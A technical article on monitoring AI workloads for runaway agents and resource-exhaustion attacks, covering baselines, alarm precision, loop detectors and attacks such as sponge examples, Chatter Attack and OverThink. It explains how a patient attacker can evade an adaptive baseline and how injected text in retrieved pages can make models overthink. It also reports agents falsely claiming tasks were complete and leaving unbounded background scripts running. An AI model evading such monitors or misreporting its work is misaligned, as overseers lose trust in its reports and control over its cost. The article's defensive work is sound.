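Token counts are far from normally distributed. In Alibaba's traffic, Xiang and colleagues found that the best model for input lengths in general-purpose services combined two heavy-tailed distributions, Pareto and log-normal, so a few inputs are much longer than the rest. Output lengths mostly followed an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are equal. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean is therefore set at four times the mean, and it would falsely flag $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of harmless answers, compared with 0.135% if lengths were normally distributed.

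Another consequence of the exponential shape, as Xiang and colleagues point out, is that an answer's length so far doesn't help predict how much is left. If answers average 400 tokens, one that has already reached 2,000 will on average continue for another 400. An operator therefore can't tell from length alone that an answer is stuck, at least until the length becomes extremely improbable. Under an exponential model, an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 13.8 times the mean length.

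Reasoning models add more variation. In the same data, their intermediate reasoning could average four times the length of the final answer, and the split between reasoning and answer clustered around two typical values. A baseline built on a single average would describe neither cluster well.

An agent's token use varies even when it repeats the same job. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that, across four runs of each coding problem, the most expensive run generally used twice as many tokens as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) repeated 48 tasks at least eight times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and also found a wide spread. A session that uses twice the usual number of tokens is therefore weak evidence of trouble.

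Resource use also depends on the conditions of the work, sometimes more than on its difficulty. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on tidier and messier versions of the same code. Across 27 tasks, agents used between 47% fewer and 44% more input tokens on the tidier version. According to research reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), an agent's token use depends on the model, the language and the software around the model, and only weakly on how hard experts consider the task. Failed attempts also use more tokens than successful ones, so high use can be a sign of ordinary failure.

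One way to cope with this is to forecast each run as it unfolds. TokenCast predicts a range for the total at four points during a task. Its ranges were wider than the ones the model itself predicted, but they missed the actual total by less and scored better on a measure that penalises both width and misses. An operator could raise an alarm when a run leaves its predicted range, though a range fitted to normal runs will include the normal amount of waste.

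### Whose normal?

An operator can compare a session with the same user's past sessions, with other sessions doing the same task, or with sessions across all users and agents.

| Baseline | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per user or key | A change in one customer's habits | Little history for new or occasional customers |
| Per task | A job that costs far more than others of its kind | Depends on accurate task labels |
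| Per fleet | A change that affects everyone, such as a faulty update | A few large customers dominate it |

The fleet baseline looks especially weak in Alibaba's data. Xiang and colleagues found that 29 of one model's 2,412 clients sent 90% of its requests. When one of the largest clients became busier, the average input length of the whole service fell because that client sends short inputs. But a client with 0.01% of the traffic could increase its use tenfold and raise the total by less than 0.1%.

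The same data support per-client baselines. Over 48 hours, the top clients were stable in most respects, including input and output length, but their request rates fluctuated. One client of an image model sent only images of about 1,200 tokens each for a whole day. For such clients, a change in a usually stable feature, such as input length, is better evidence of abnormal use than a change in request rate. A client may also be an application with thousands of users, whose individual habits the provider can't separate.

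Different agents need different metrics and limits. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections. It suggests, for example, tracking outgoing email for a customer-support agent and executed commands for a coding agent.

A new user has no history, so the operator can start from the task's average and shift towards the user's own as data arrive. With $n$ sessions averaging $\bar{x}$ and a task average of $\mu_{\text{task}}$, the estimate is

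$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{n\bar{x}+\kappa\mu_{\text{task}}}{n+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how many sessions' worth of weight the task average gets. Take $\kappa = 20$, a task average of 100,000 tokens and a user who averages 40,000. After five sessions the estimate is 88,000, and after 200 it is about 45,000.

### Baselines that move, and baselines that learn the attack

A baseline can also go out of date. Zhang, Huang and colleagues note in *FineServe* that the release of a new model can quickly redirect traffic, causing a surge in requests and changing their typical length. To measure drift, they compared the distributions of requests per second in neighbouring five-minute windows, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

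$$KS_i = \sup_x \left|\hat{F}_i(x)-\hat{F}_{i+1}(x)\right|.$$

Here $\hat{F}_i(x)$ is the share of seconds in window $i$ with at most $x$ requests. The statistic is 0 if the windows have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters drifted most. Very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, drifted little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models are cheap enough to attract many kinds of application, and that the demands of these applications change more.

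Limits tuned on one model may therefore fail on another. An operator who releases a new version can keep a separate baseline for it and rely on generous fixed limits until it has some usage history. This is harder for a customer whose provider changes a model without announcing it.

The usual remedy for drift is to let the baseline adapt, but an adaptive baseline will also adapt to an attack. Axelsson (2000) notes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that an attacker may teach an anomaly detection system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

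The arithmetic of an EWMA baseline shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the operator updates the baseline every five minutes with $\lambda = 0.01$. If use jumps to a higher level and stays there, the baseline absorbs 94% of the jump within a day. A patient attacker can avoid even the first alarm. If use rises by $g$ at every reading, the gap between use and baseline settles at $g/\lambda$, so leaving random variation aside, a three-sigma alarm never fires while

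$$g < 3\lambda\sigma.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the attacker can add almost 0.03 standard deviations every five minutes, or 8.6 standard deviations a day. If the baseline were frozen, this increase would trigger the alarm after about eight hours.

The baseline can also be contaminated from the start. Suppose an account normally uses about 1 million tokens an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.2 million, but during a tenth of the baseline period a thief pushes the total to 10 million. The mean becomes 1.9 million, the standard deviation 2.7 million and the three-sigma limit slightly over 10 million, so the theft falls just inside the normal range. A limit based on the median and MAD would be about 1.7 million and would catch the theft, but it too would fail if the theft filled half the period.

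No setting of $\lambda$ solves both problems, because a sudden popular release and a sudden theft can produce the same usage curve. A sensible compromise is to keep two baselines, one that adapts quickly for daily use and one frozen from a period that someone has checked, and to have a person approve any large change to the frozen one.

### Testing AWS's advice

AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, then sending a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. It says that detectors set up with too little history produce false positives that erode confidence in the whole system.

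Even a perfect baseline would produce many. Suppose a metric is normally distributed and the operator reads it every five minutes, or 288 times a day. By chance, 4.55% of readings fall outside two standard deviations, which gives

$$288 \times 0.0455 \approx 13$$

false warnings per metric per day. At three standard deviations there is still nearly one critical alert a day. AWS names four metrics to watch, so a company with 50 agents would have 200 series, about 2,600 false warnings and 155 false critical alerts every day. More history wouldn't help, because the width of the band produces these alarms.

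AWS doesn't prescribe a five-minute interval, and hourly readings would cut the warnings to about one per metric per day. Its CloudWatch service also fits a band that adapts to seasonal patterns and trends, so real counts will differ. But assuming a normal distribution is generous, given the token counts in the traces.

Requiring three unusual readings in a row would reduce the 13 daily warnings to about one every five weeks if readings were independent. They usually aren't, so the real improvement would be smaller. A two-sigma band seems better suited to a dashboard than to alerts that interrupt someone.

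The two to four weeks of data contain thousands of five-minute readings, which is plenty for an overall average, but they cover each hour of the week only two to four times. A standard deviation estimated from two Monday mornings is almost useless, and a month-end job may not appear at all. Pooling similar hours, such as all weekday mornings, makes better use of a short history.

### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

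The width of the band matters even more when the operator is looking for attacks, because attacks are rare. Let $I$ mean that a session is malicious and $A$ that it raises an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the precision is

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid\neg I)}.$$

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and ten are malicious. A detector catches 99% of them and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It finds 9.9 attacks on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so the precision is

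$$\frac{9.9}{9.9+999.99}\approx 1\%.$$

At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 84 hours of work a day. Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change the precision. To make half the alarms genuine, the operator would need to reduce the false positive rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small network of computers that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each. Even if every intrusion was detected, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 meant that only 66% of alarms were real. At one in 1,000, about 2% were. He thought most people would stop trusting a system well before that, probably by the time half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it with computer security staff.

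A detector's precision depends on how common the problem is. If one session in a thousand involved a runaway agent, the same detector would catch 990 such sessions and raise 999 false alarms, a precision of about 50%. A mediocre detector may therefore be quite useful against runaway agents but nearly useless against rare attacks.

A second check of the flagged sessions can help. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a design in which lightweight statistical detectors pick out unusual sessions and a slower analysis then examines their prompts, outputs and tool calls. Resource exhaustion is one of the categories it looks for. The overview gives no error rates, but if, for example, the second stage kept 95% of the real attacks and rejected 99% of the false alarms, the daily list would shrink from about 1,010 sessions to 19, nine of them attacks. This works only if the second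 stage doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, so it should examine something other than the resource figures.

### Simple and deep detectors

Researchers have proposed many neural networks for detecting anomalies in time series, but the evidence that they beat simpler methods is weak. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular test sets from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and others, and concluded that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws: anomalies so obvious that one line of code could find them, unrealistically many anomalies, wrong labels, or anomalies placed mostly near the end. They argued that much of the field's progress might be illusory.

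The scoring was often flawed too. Under a common practice called point adjustment, a detector that flags a single moment of a long anomaly gets credit for detecting all of it. A detector that fires at random has a good chance of flagging at least one moment of a long anomaly, so it can earn a high score.

A newer benchmark, TSB-AD, is meant to fix these problems. It contains 1,070 selected series from 40 datasets, including server metrics, and separates the data for tuning a detector from the final test data, according to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026). *PaAno+* (2026) adds that the benchmark excludes point adjustment. Liu and Paparrizos, who built it, found that classical methods and simpler neural networks outperformed complex ones, according to the summary in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025).

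Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, go further. Their detector predicts each reading as a weighted sum of the previous $p$ readings,

$$\hat{y}_t = w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_j y_{t-j},$$

and uses the squared error $(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2$ as the score. Ordinary least squares gives the weights directly, without the repeated adjustments that train a neural network. They report that this matches or beats leading deep detectors across a range of benchmarks with orders of magnitude less computation. They also prove that for one class of random processes, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, the squared error captures everything that a more elaborate probability model would. Token traffic changes its behaviour over time, so the proof is less reassuring here than the test results.

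Deep methods have had some successes. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) found that variational autoencoders, which learn a probability distribution over normal readings, were good at finding anomalies in a pattern's shape. General-purpose time-series models struggled to beat purpose-built detectors. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) improved such general models by adapting them to each series' normal behaviour, and compared them with one-line rules on 361 series. The gains did not extend to some series, including those with very simple repeating patterns and those with unstable training data, which are common in AI traffic. The surveys reviewed in *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) agree that no single detector is best for everything.

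Good benchmark scores may not carry over to rare attacks. According to *PaAno+*, about 4.5% of the time steps in TSB-AD's single-metric test series are anomalous. In the example of ten malicious sessions in a million, the share is 0.001%. If a detector caught 99% of anomalies with a 0.1% false positive rate, about 98% of its alarms would be real at the benchmark's share, but only about 1% at the service's. Before adopting a complex detector, an operator can replay a few weeks of the service's own traffic with simulated attacks added, and test whether the detector beats a robust z-score and a CUSUM when each is limited to as many daily alarms as staff can check.

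## Detecting runaway agents: loops, retries and recursive delegation

An agent runs away when each step triggers another and nothing reliably ends the sequence. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this an infinite agentic loop. Since every agent works in a loop, Hou and colleagues look for loops that lack an effective limit. In the open-source project Bisheng, for example, they found code that calls the model again as long as the model keeps requesting web searches, so only the model's own output can end the loop.

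### How one task becomes thousands of calls

The simplest runaway is a failed step that the agent keeps retrying. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of attempts before a success is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, an agent that retries until it succeeds makes an average of $1/(1-p)$ attempts. That is two attempts when half of them fail and 100 when 99% do. With a permanent error, such as a malformed record, $p$ is 1 and the retries never end. Retries also multiply across layers of software. If a tool, the agent that calls it and the scheduler that runs the agent each make up to three attempts, one step can cause 27 calls.

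Delegation grows faster. If every agent starts $b$ subagents, down to depth $d$, the total number of agents is

$$1+b+b^2+\dots+b^d=\frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1} \qquad (b \neq 1).$$

With $b=3$ and $d=6$, the total is 1,093 agents, although no agent started more than three others. Two thirds of them are in the last generation, so a depth limit of five would have kept the total to 364. Agents can also multiply faster than a monitor can react. If each agent starts its subagents a minute after it begins, there are 40 agents after three minutes and 1,093 after six. Tool results can branch in the same way, as in the Forcepoint simulation, where each source contained further topics for the agent to pursue.

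The growing conversation adds to these costs, especially if the agent starts with long instructions and files. If the first call has $c$ tokens of input and each step adds $k$, the earlier total of $k\,n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ calls becomes

$$nc+k\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. Take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 2,000 at each step. Over 100 steps it reads 10.9 million tokens. Over the first 50 it reads only 2.95 million, so an alarm that stops it halfway saves 73% of the input. About 98% of the 10.9 million tokens are text that the model has already read. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the input bill falls by about 88%, but it still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

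These mechanisms combine in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, which Hou and colleagues describe. Whenever the model's reply is empty, the assistant adds a message asking for "a real output" and tries again. It has no retry limit, and each retry is longer than the last.

### Compaction and lost progress

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, many agents *compact* it by replacing the older text with a summary. If the summary omits the fact that a job is finished, the agent may do the job again, approach the limit again and trigger another compaction. This loop can continue until the money or the usage allowance runs out, because compaction keeps the agent from reaching the text limit, which would otherwise make it fail.

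Compaction can also leave too little room for work. If the limit is $C$ tokens, compaction leaves $S$ tokens, and each step adds $k$ tokens, the agent gets about $(C-S)/k$ steps before it has to compact again. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per step, a 20,000-token summary leaves room for 90 steps, while 190,000 tokens of retained text leave room for five.

This may be what happened to Doom666, who posted *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop* on OpenAI's developer forum. Doom666 describes asking Codex for a small change to a website project. Codex announced the changes it would make, compacted the conversation and announced them again, sometimes returning to work it had already finished. By morning the user's weekly allowance had gone from 100% to zero. The user slept through most of the nine hours but saw the same pattern on resuming the chat later. A new chat in the same project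 completed the same change quickly, which suggests that the old conversation was the cause.

*GPT-5.6*, a post on the same forum, gives more detailed measurements from the logs of Codex sessions that were supposed to generate images on July 29, 2026. The logs contained about 25,660 calls and no completed images. There were 399 compactions that day, and several sessions compacted 13 or 14 times within a minute. One session initialised 76 times in 29.3 hours, or once every 23 minutes, although the post gives 5.5 minutes. The user who posted the figures attributes them to a fault in the client that made it restart and compact repeatedly.

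The logs showed no authentication, quota, rate-limit or image-generation error, so an alarm on errors would have missed the problem. An alarm on volume would have been little better, because the same user's larger jobs earlier in July had made more calls and finished normally. The user also found 9.31 billion tokens of context traffic over a wider period, 97.9% of it cached. That percentage isn't suspicious in itself, because it was almost the same in the healthy 100-step example. The number of compactions per hour and the lack of finished images are much better evidence of a runaway agent.

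### Agents that keep answering each other

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, chat accounts and their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers test them for two weeks. Their work on loops began when an owner saw two agents in what looked like an endless exchange, panicked and took one of them down. It was a false alarm, as a person had been joining in every few messages and prompting the replies.

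The researchers then tried to cause a real loop in four ways:

1. They asked an agent called Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at increasing intervals and stopped after about three minutes.
2. They asked Ash to keep updating a file and to monitor it. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
3. They had Ash compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
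4. They told both agents to answer each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that every attempt used a disproportionate amount of resources, which is hard to reconcile with the first one. The nine-day conversation also averaged only about 6,700 tokens a day, less than the agent in the 100-step example reads in its first call, so no reasonable spending alarm would have caught it. A better signal is the number of consecutive messages two agents exchange without a human message. Counting these would have caught the relay without flagging the pair in the original false alarm. It would have missed the background scripts, which could run without calling a model and would appear only in the host's process records.

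### The accounting agent

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a far more expensive case from the latest AI risk report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress.

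Churchill (2026) adds the cause in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a second-hand account on the website of the company Workloft. A global financial-services provider had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and allowed it to read and change internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a field with no usable content), and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. Without any involvement from an attacker, the agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction instead of stopping or asking a person.

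The agent was probably making many calls at once, not just running a simple retry loop, though neither Help Net Security nor Churchill says so. The figures work out to over four calls a second, at about $3.33 per call. If the agent had waited for each answer before making its next call, every answer would have had to arrive within a quarter of a second, which is implausible for such expensive calls.

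At that rate, a limit of 200 calls per session would have stopped the agent after about 48 seconds and $670. An alarm based on daily billing data would have gone off only after the agent had spent the whole $50,000.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), an earlier edition of the report, advises security teams to monitor the order of an agent's tool calls and to alert on sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens. However, an agent's ratio can also rise during normal operation. If the agent in the 100-step example writes 500 tokens at each step, its ratio rises from 20 to 416. An operator should therefore compare an agent's ratio with the ratios of other sessions at the same step.

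### Khan's catalogue of overruns

It takes many cases to show which mechanisms recur. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, collects reports of agents that overran their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. Each project had at least 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and either offered a budget setting or had an issue about excessive cost. Khan searched the trackers for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit", and kept 110 entries from 2023 to 2026, each with a quotation from the original discussion. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are feature requests and five are borderline.

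A second person classified the entries without seeing the first set of labels. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. They agreed on 89.4% of cases, for a kappa of 0.837, which is strong. However, they were choosing between "fixed bug", "unfixed bug", "maintainer's statement" and "feature request". The count of 63 comes from a separate grouping that Khan describes as editorial, and 82 of the 110 entries carry one of the two bug labels. The kappa therefore shows that people can reliably distinguish bug reports from requests, and it supports the exact figure of 63 less directly.

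Khan also sorted all 110 entries, including the unconfirmed ones, into eight mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No built-in budget limit | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to many subagents | 11 | 6 |
| Model settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
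| Images and other media inflating costs | 6 | 2 |

The raters agreed only moderately on the mechanism (kappa 0.44), so the counts are approximate. Some disagreement is expected because one incident can involve several mechanisms, such as a retry that also lengthens the context. The raters agreed most on poor visibility of costs (0.78) and on images and other media (0.65). Retries, growing context and delegation together account for 51 entries. Many of the others describe conditions that let an overrun go unnoticed or unchecked.

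The catalogue includes two reports of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, getting stuck in compaction loops. In one, the user spent $235 in four days. The discussion of the other linked to at least ten similar complaints from August to December 2025, so the problem is not limited to Codex.

We can't tell from these cases how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget problems and then searched them for more, and the sample has no closed products such as Cursor. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without requiring any sign of a budget problem and found candidate cases in 12. But only one person classified those cases, a single complaint was enough for a project to count, and the number of agent runs that went well is unknown. The dates also need checking, because Khan attributes 109 cases to searches in summer and autumn 2025 but counts 15 from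 2026.

### Finding loops before an agent runs

Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This isn't surprising, since prevented overruns rarely produce complaints, but the finding is still a good reason to look for loops before an agent goes into use. Hou and colleagues do this with IAL-Scan, a program that analyses an agent's source code. It draws a graph of which operations can lead to which others, including connections that the agent framework makes implicitly. It then finds groups of operations that can lead back to one another, and reports any that can keep calling a model or adding to stored text without an effective limit.

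The limit has to cover the whole loop. A ten-turn limit on a subagent doesn't help if its supervisor can restart it forever.

The graph analysis produced 340 candidates from 6,549 code repositories. A language model narrowed them to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The largest groups were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). The six false positives had limits in places the program failed to recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

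The researchers counted a loop as "confirmed" if they judged the code capable of looping without limit, whether or not anyone had seen it do so. The language-model filter's results also varied. Three runs on the same candidates found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, and a smaller model found only 41. The researchers also found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed by examining the alerts of two rival methods. IAL-Scan therefore found at most 68 of 75 loops in the 264 projects compared, and the number it missed elsewhere is unknown.

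By design, IAL-Scan excludes loops that are visible only in the meaning of the text. An agent with a 500-step limit passes the check even if it spends all 500 steps rewording the same search. Detecting such loops requires monitoring the agent while it runs.

### Matching repeated steps

The runtime check that takes the least compute looks for identical tool calls. The monitoring software converts each step into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text, and compares it with the hashes of recent steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes hashing each action together with its result. Including the result is sensible because it separates repeated calls that return something new from those that add nothing.

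A hash changes when even one character changes, so the check misses an agent that searches for "ledger null error" and then "null error in ledger". It also misses a repeated failing call if the error message includes the time. The operator can remove times and request numbers before hashing, but that won't help with the reworded search.

The check also flags polling, in which an agent repeatedly asks whether a long job has finished. An agent that checks a software build every 30 seconds for an hour makes 120 identical calls and may get "still running" every time. Exempting status checks until the job's longest normal duration has passed allows ordinary polling but still catches cases like the failed Codex sessions, which spent their time polling for images. Polling can still be wasteful, since 120 checks in a 100,000-token conversation use 12 million tokens of input.

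*TIDE* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, uses a stricter test. When an agent returns to an earlier state, the method treats the steps since that state as a possible cycle. It counts them as a cycle only if the same steps occurred immediately before and they contain no smaller cycle. It therefore doesn't count an agent as looping if the agent returns once to a menu to choose something else. A monitor using this test would raise an alarm later, because a full cycle has to repeat first.

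To catch reworded steps, software can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two steps with embeddings $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w})=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent is probably stuck when consecutive actions score above 0.95. But an agent that alternates between searching and editing can loop forever without two similar steps in a row, so it is safer to compare each step with the last 20 or so. The method also flags legitimate repetitive work, such as making the same correction in 200 files.

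### How accurate cycle detectors are

In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested several of these ideas at IBM. They built a stock-market assistant in which a supervisor directed a search agent and a stock agent, and ran 525 questions through it with each of three sets of instructions. They labelled 57 of the 1,575 resulting traces as bad cycles, in which the agent either hit its recursion limit or kept regenerating information it already had.

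They compared four detectors. The first counts how often one operation calls another and flags unusually high counts. The second looks for sequences of operations that recur unusually often. The third uses embeddings to compare the outputs of operations that share a parent. The fourth runs the sequence test, then uses embeddings to confirm what it finds. In the results, recall is the share of bad cycles that a detector catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

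| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call counts | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Repeated sequences | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Counting calls is nearly useless because healthy agents also make the same kind of call many times. The similarity test raised 267 false alarms, mainly because long lists of share prices for different companies had very similar embeddings. Combining the sequence and similarity tests works much better because few healthy runs both repeat a sequence and produce near-identical outputs. It also takes less computation, since the software computes embeddings only for runs that repeat a sequence.

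The combined detector would probably be less accurate elsewhere. George and colleagues chose its settings using the same traces they tested it on, and all the traces come from one application. Bad cycles may also be rarer in real use. The figures imply about 30 false alarms among 1,518 healthy runs, or 2%. If only one run in a thousand contained a bad cycle, compared with one in 28 here, precision would fall from 62% to about 4%. An alarm with that precision might justify a second automatic check, but not stopping the agent.

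### Counting depth, breadth and totals

Delegation can grow out of control even when no agent repeats itself, because each subagent may receive a different task. To detect this, the software gives each new agent its parent's depth plus one and the identifier of the original task, then adds one to that task's count of agents.

The total number of agents, the depth of delegation and the number of subagents per agent all matter. A depth limit of three still allows 1,111 agents if each agent may start ten others, and a limit of three subagents per agent allows any number of agents if nothing limits depth. Monitoring the total can detect both problems, while depth and breadth help to explain them. The software should check the counts before it starts an agent, since a reading every five minutes could miss most of the growth.

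These counters fail when the link to the parent is lost. In the *GPT-5.6* logs, large batches of sessions started through an automation route instead of the usual subagent route, with about 280 launches in 32 hours. A script or scheduled job that starts an agent can also break the link. Counting new sessions per account would cover these cases, though it would also flag someone who starts a large job on purpose.

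### Measuring progress

Repetition and growth are only indirect signs of a runaway. A more direct test is whether the work is advancing, using a measure suited to the task, such as ledger entries reconciled, tests passed or images completed. An alarm goes off when the measure hasn't improved for $N$ steps. This test works even if the agent words every step differently, and it would have flagged the Codex sessions with no images long before their 25,660th call.

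Activity is a poor measure of progress. Doom666's agent kept returning to finished work, so a count of edits could have looked normal all night, while a comparison of the project's files at midnight and at six might have shown little difference. Agents' own reports are also unreliable. Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some tasks have no natural measure of progress. During their nine-day conversation, Ash and Flux designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested.

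The hardest choice is how long to let an agent go without progress before raising an alarm. If a healthy agent has a probability $q$ of making measurable progress at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance of $N$ steps without progress is $(1-q)^N$. When $q$ is 10%, the chance of going 66 steps without progress is less than one in a thousand. For a difficult bug, where $q$ might be 2%, it takes 342 steps for the chance to fall that low. With the context growth of the 100-step example and no compaction, an agent that is stuck from the start would read about 5 million tokens before an alarm set at 66 steps and about 120 million before one set at 342.

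## Detecting inputs built to exhaust a model or its servers

An AI system can use excessive resources even without a loop in its software, because an attacker can write an input that makes the model or its server do far more work than the input's size suggests. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks rely on a flood of requests, but this kind needs only a few, and each can look harmless. Filters that count requests or measure their size therefore often miss these attacks, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*.

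Each attack increases the use of a different resource and leaves other measurements unchanged. The entries below follow from how the attacks work, but researchers have measured only some of them.

| Resource attacked | What rises | What stays normal |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per inference | Power or energy for the same work | Request rate, answer length and often the answer itself |
| Output length | Output tokens, request duration, running requests, KV cache use | Request rate and input length |
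| Hidden reasoning | Reasoning tokens, wait for the first visible word | Length of the visible answer |
| Speculative decoding | GPU time per output token | Request rate and the price per token |
| Scheduler and KV cache | Interrupted requests, the waiting queue, everyone's TTFT | Request rate and the length of many of the attacker's answers |
| Tool calls | Calls and tokens per task | The user's request and each single call |

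### Energy

The idea became widely known through *sponge examples*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2021. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge example leaves fewer zeros in a neural network's intermediate results, so the chip skips fewer multiplications and uses more energy. The network may still return its usual answer, and Gu and colleagues warn that a monitor that checks only answer quality can miss such an attack.

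Inputs built to exhaust a model increase the energy used per inference. A chip that draws 300 watts for a tenth of a second uses 30 joules. If an input raises the draw to 360 watts for the same time, the energy rises by 20%, while the number of requests and the length of the answer stay the same.

This form of the attack matters less for today's language models, because the usual GPU software doesn't skip zeros automatically. Researchers now use "sponge attack" for almost any input that makes a model use excessive computation. Attacks on translation systems soon became more effective by targeting the point at which the model stops writing.

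### Answers that go on too long

A language model finishes an answer by producing a special token that marks the end. If that token had the same probability $h$ at every step, the average answer would be

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

tokens long. An average of 424 tokens corresponds to an $h$ of about 0.24%. Lowering $h$ to 0.0075% extends the average to more than 13,000 tokens, though the operator's logs normally contain no record of this probability.

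Older attacks directly lower the chance that the model ends its output, or push the model into repeating a phrase. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a short string of text that leads a reasoning model to open with a doubtful remark and then keep reconsidering its work. The output doesn't repeat itself word for word, which makes it harder to recognise as an attack.

They measured the effect on several models. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems, and Terminal-Bench is a set of computing tasks done on the command line.

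| Model | Task | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7b | GSM8K | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
| QwQ-32b | GSM8K | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's o3 | GSM8K | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GSM8K | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 |

The figure of 31.5 comes from a small model whose weights the researchers could inspect. They attacked o3 with text they had developed on gpt-oss-20b, and the effect was much smaller. The attack also works less well on conversational models that don't write out their reasoning.

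In the two DeepSeek-V4-Pro rows, a hostile maths question uses less than half as many tokens as a legitimate terminal task. Any fixed token limit low enough to catch the hostile questions would therefore also catch most of the legitimate tasks.

Limiting the number of requests doesn't help much either. The slides for *ThinkTrap*, another attack that prolongs answers, report that it remained powerful under strict rate limits and could cut a server's throughput to nearly zero. They call for monitoring while the model runs.

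### Reasoning the user doesn't see

OverThink, an attack Kumar and colleagues described in 2025, makes a reasoning model work on a distracting problem before it answers. The attacker can place the problem in a web page or document that an application retrieves, so the request comes from an innocent user.

When the provider hides the reasoning, the user notices only a longer wait, and the final answer may look normal. The serving engine's time to first token (TTFT) can also look normal, because that measurement ends at the first reasoning token. The count of reasoning tokens is the reliable sign of such an input, if the provider reports it.

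OverThink's effect on output length varies widely. Miao and colleagues retested four versions of it on three models, and the average output ranged from about half to seven times its normal length. They were promoting a rival attack, so they had no particular reason to make OverThink perform as well as it could. Still, their results suggest that text that greatly lengthens one model's output may not lengthen another's at all.

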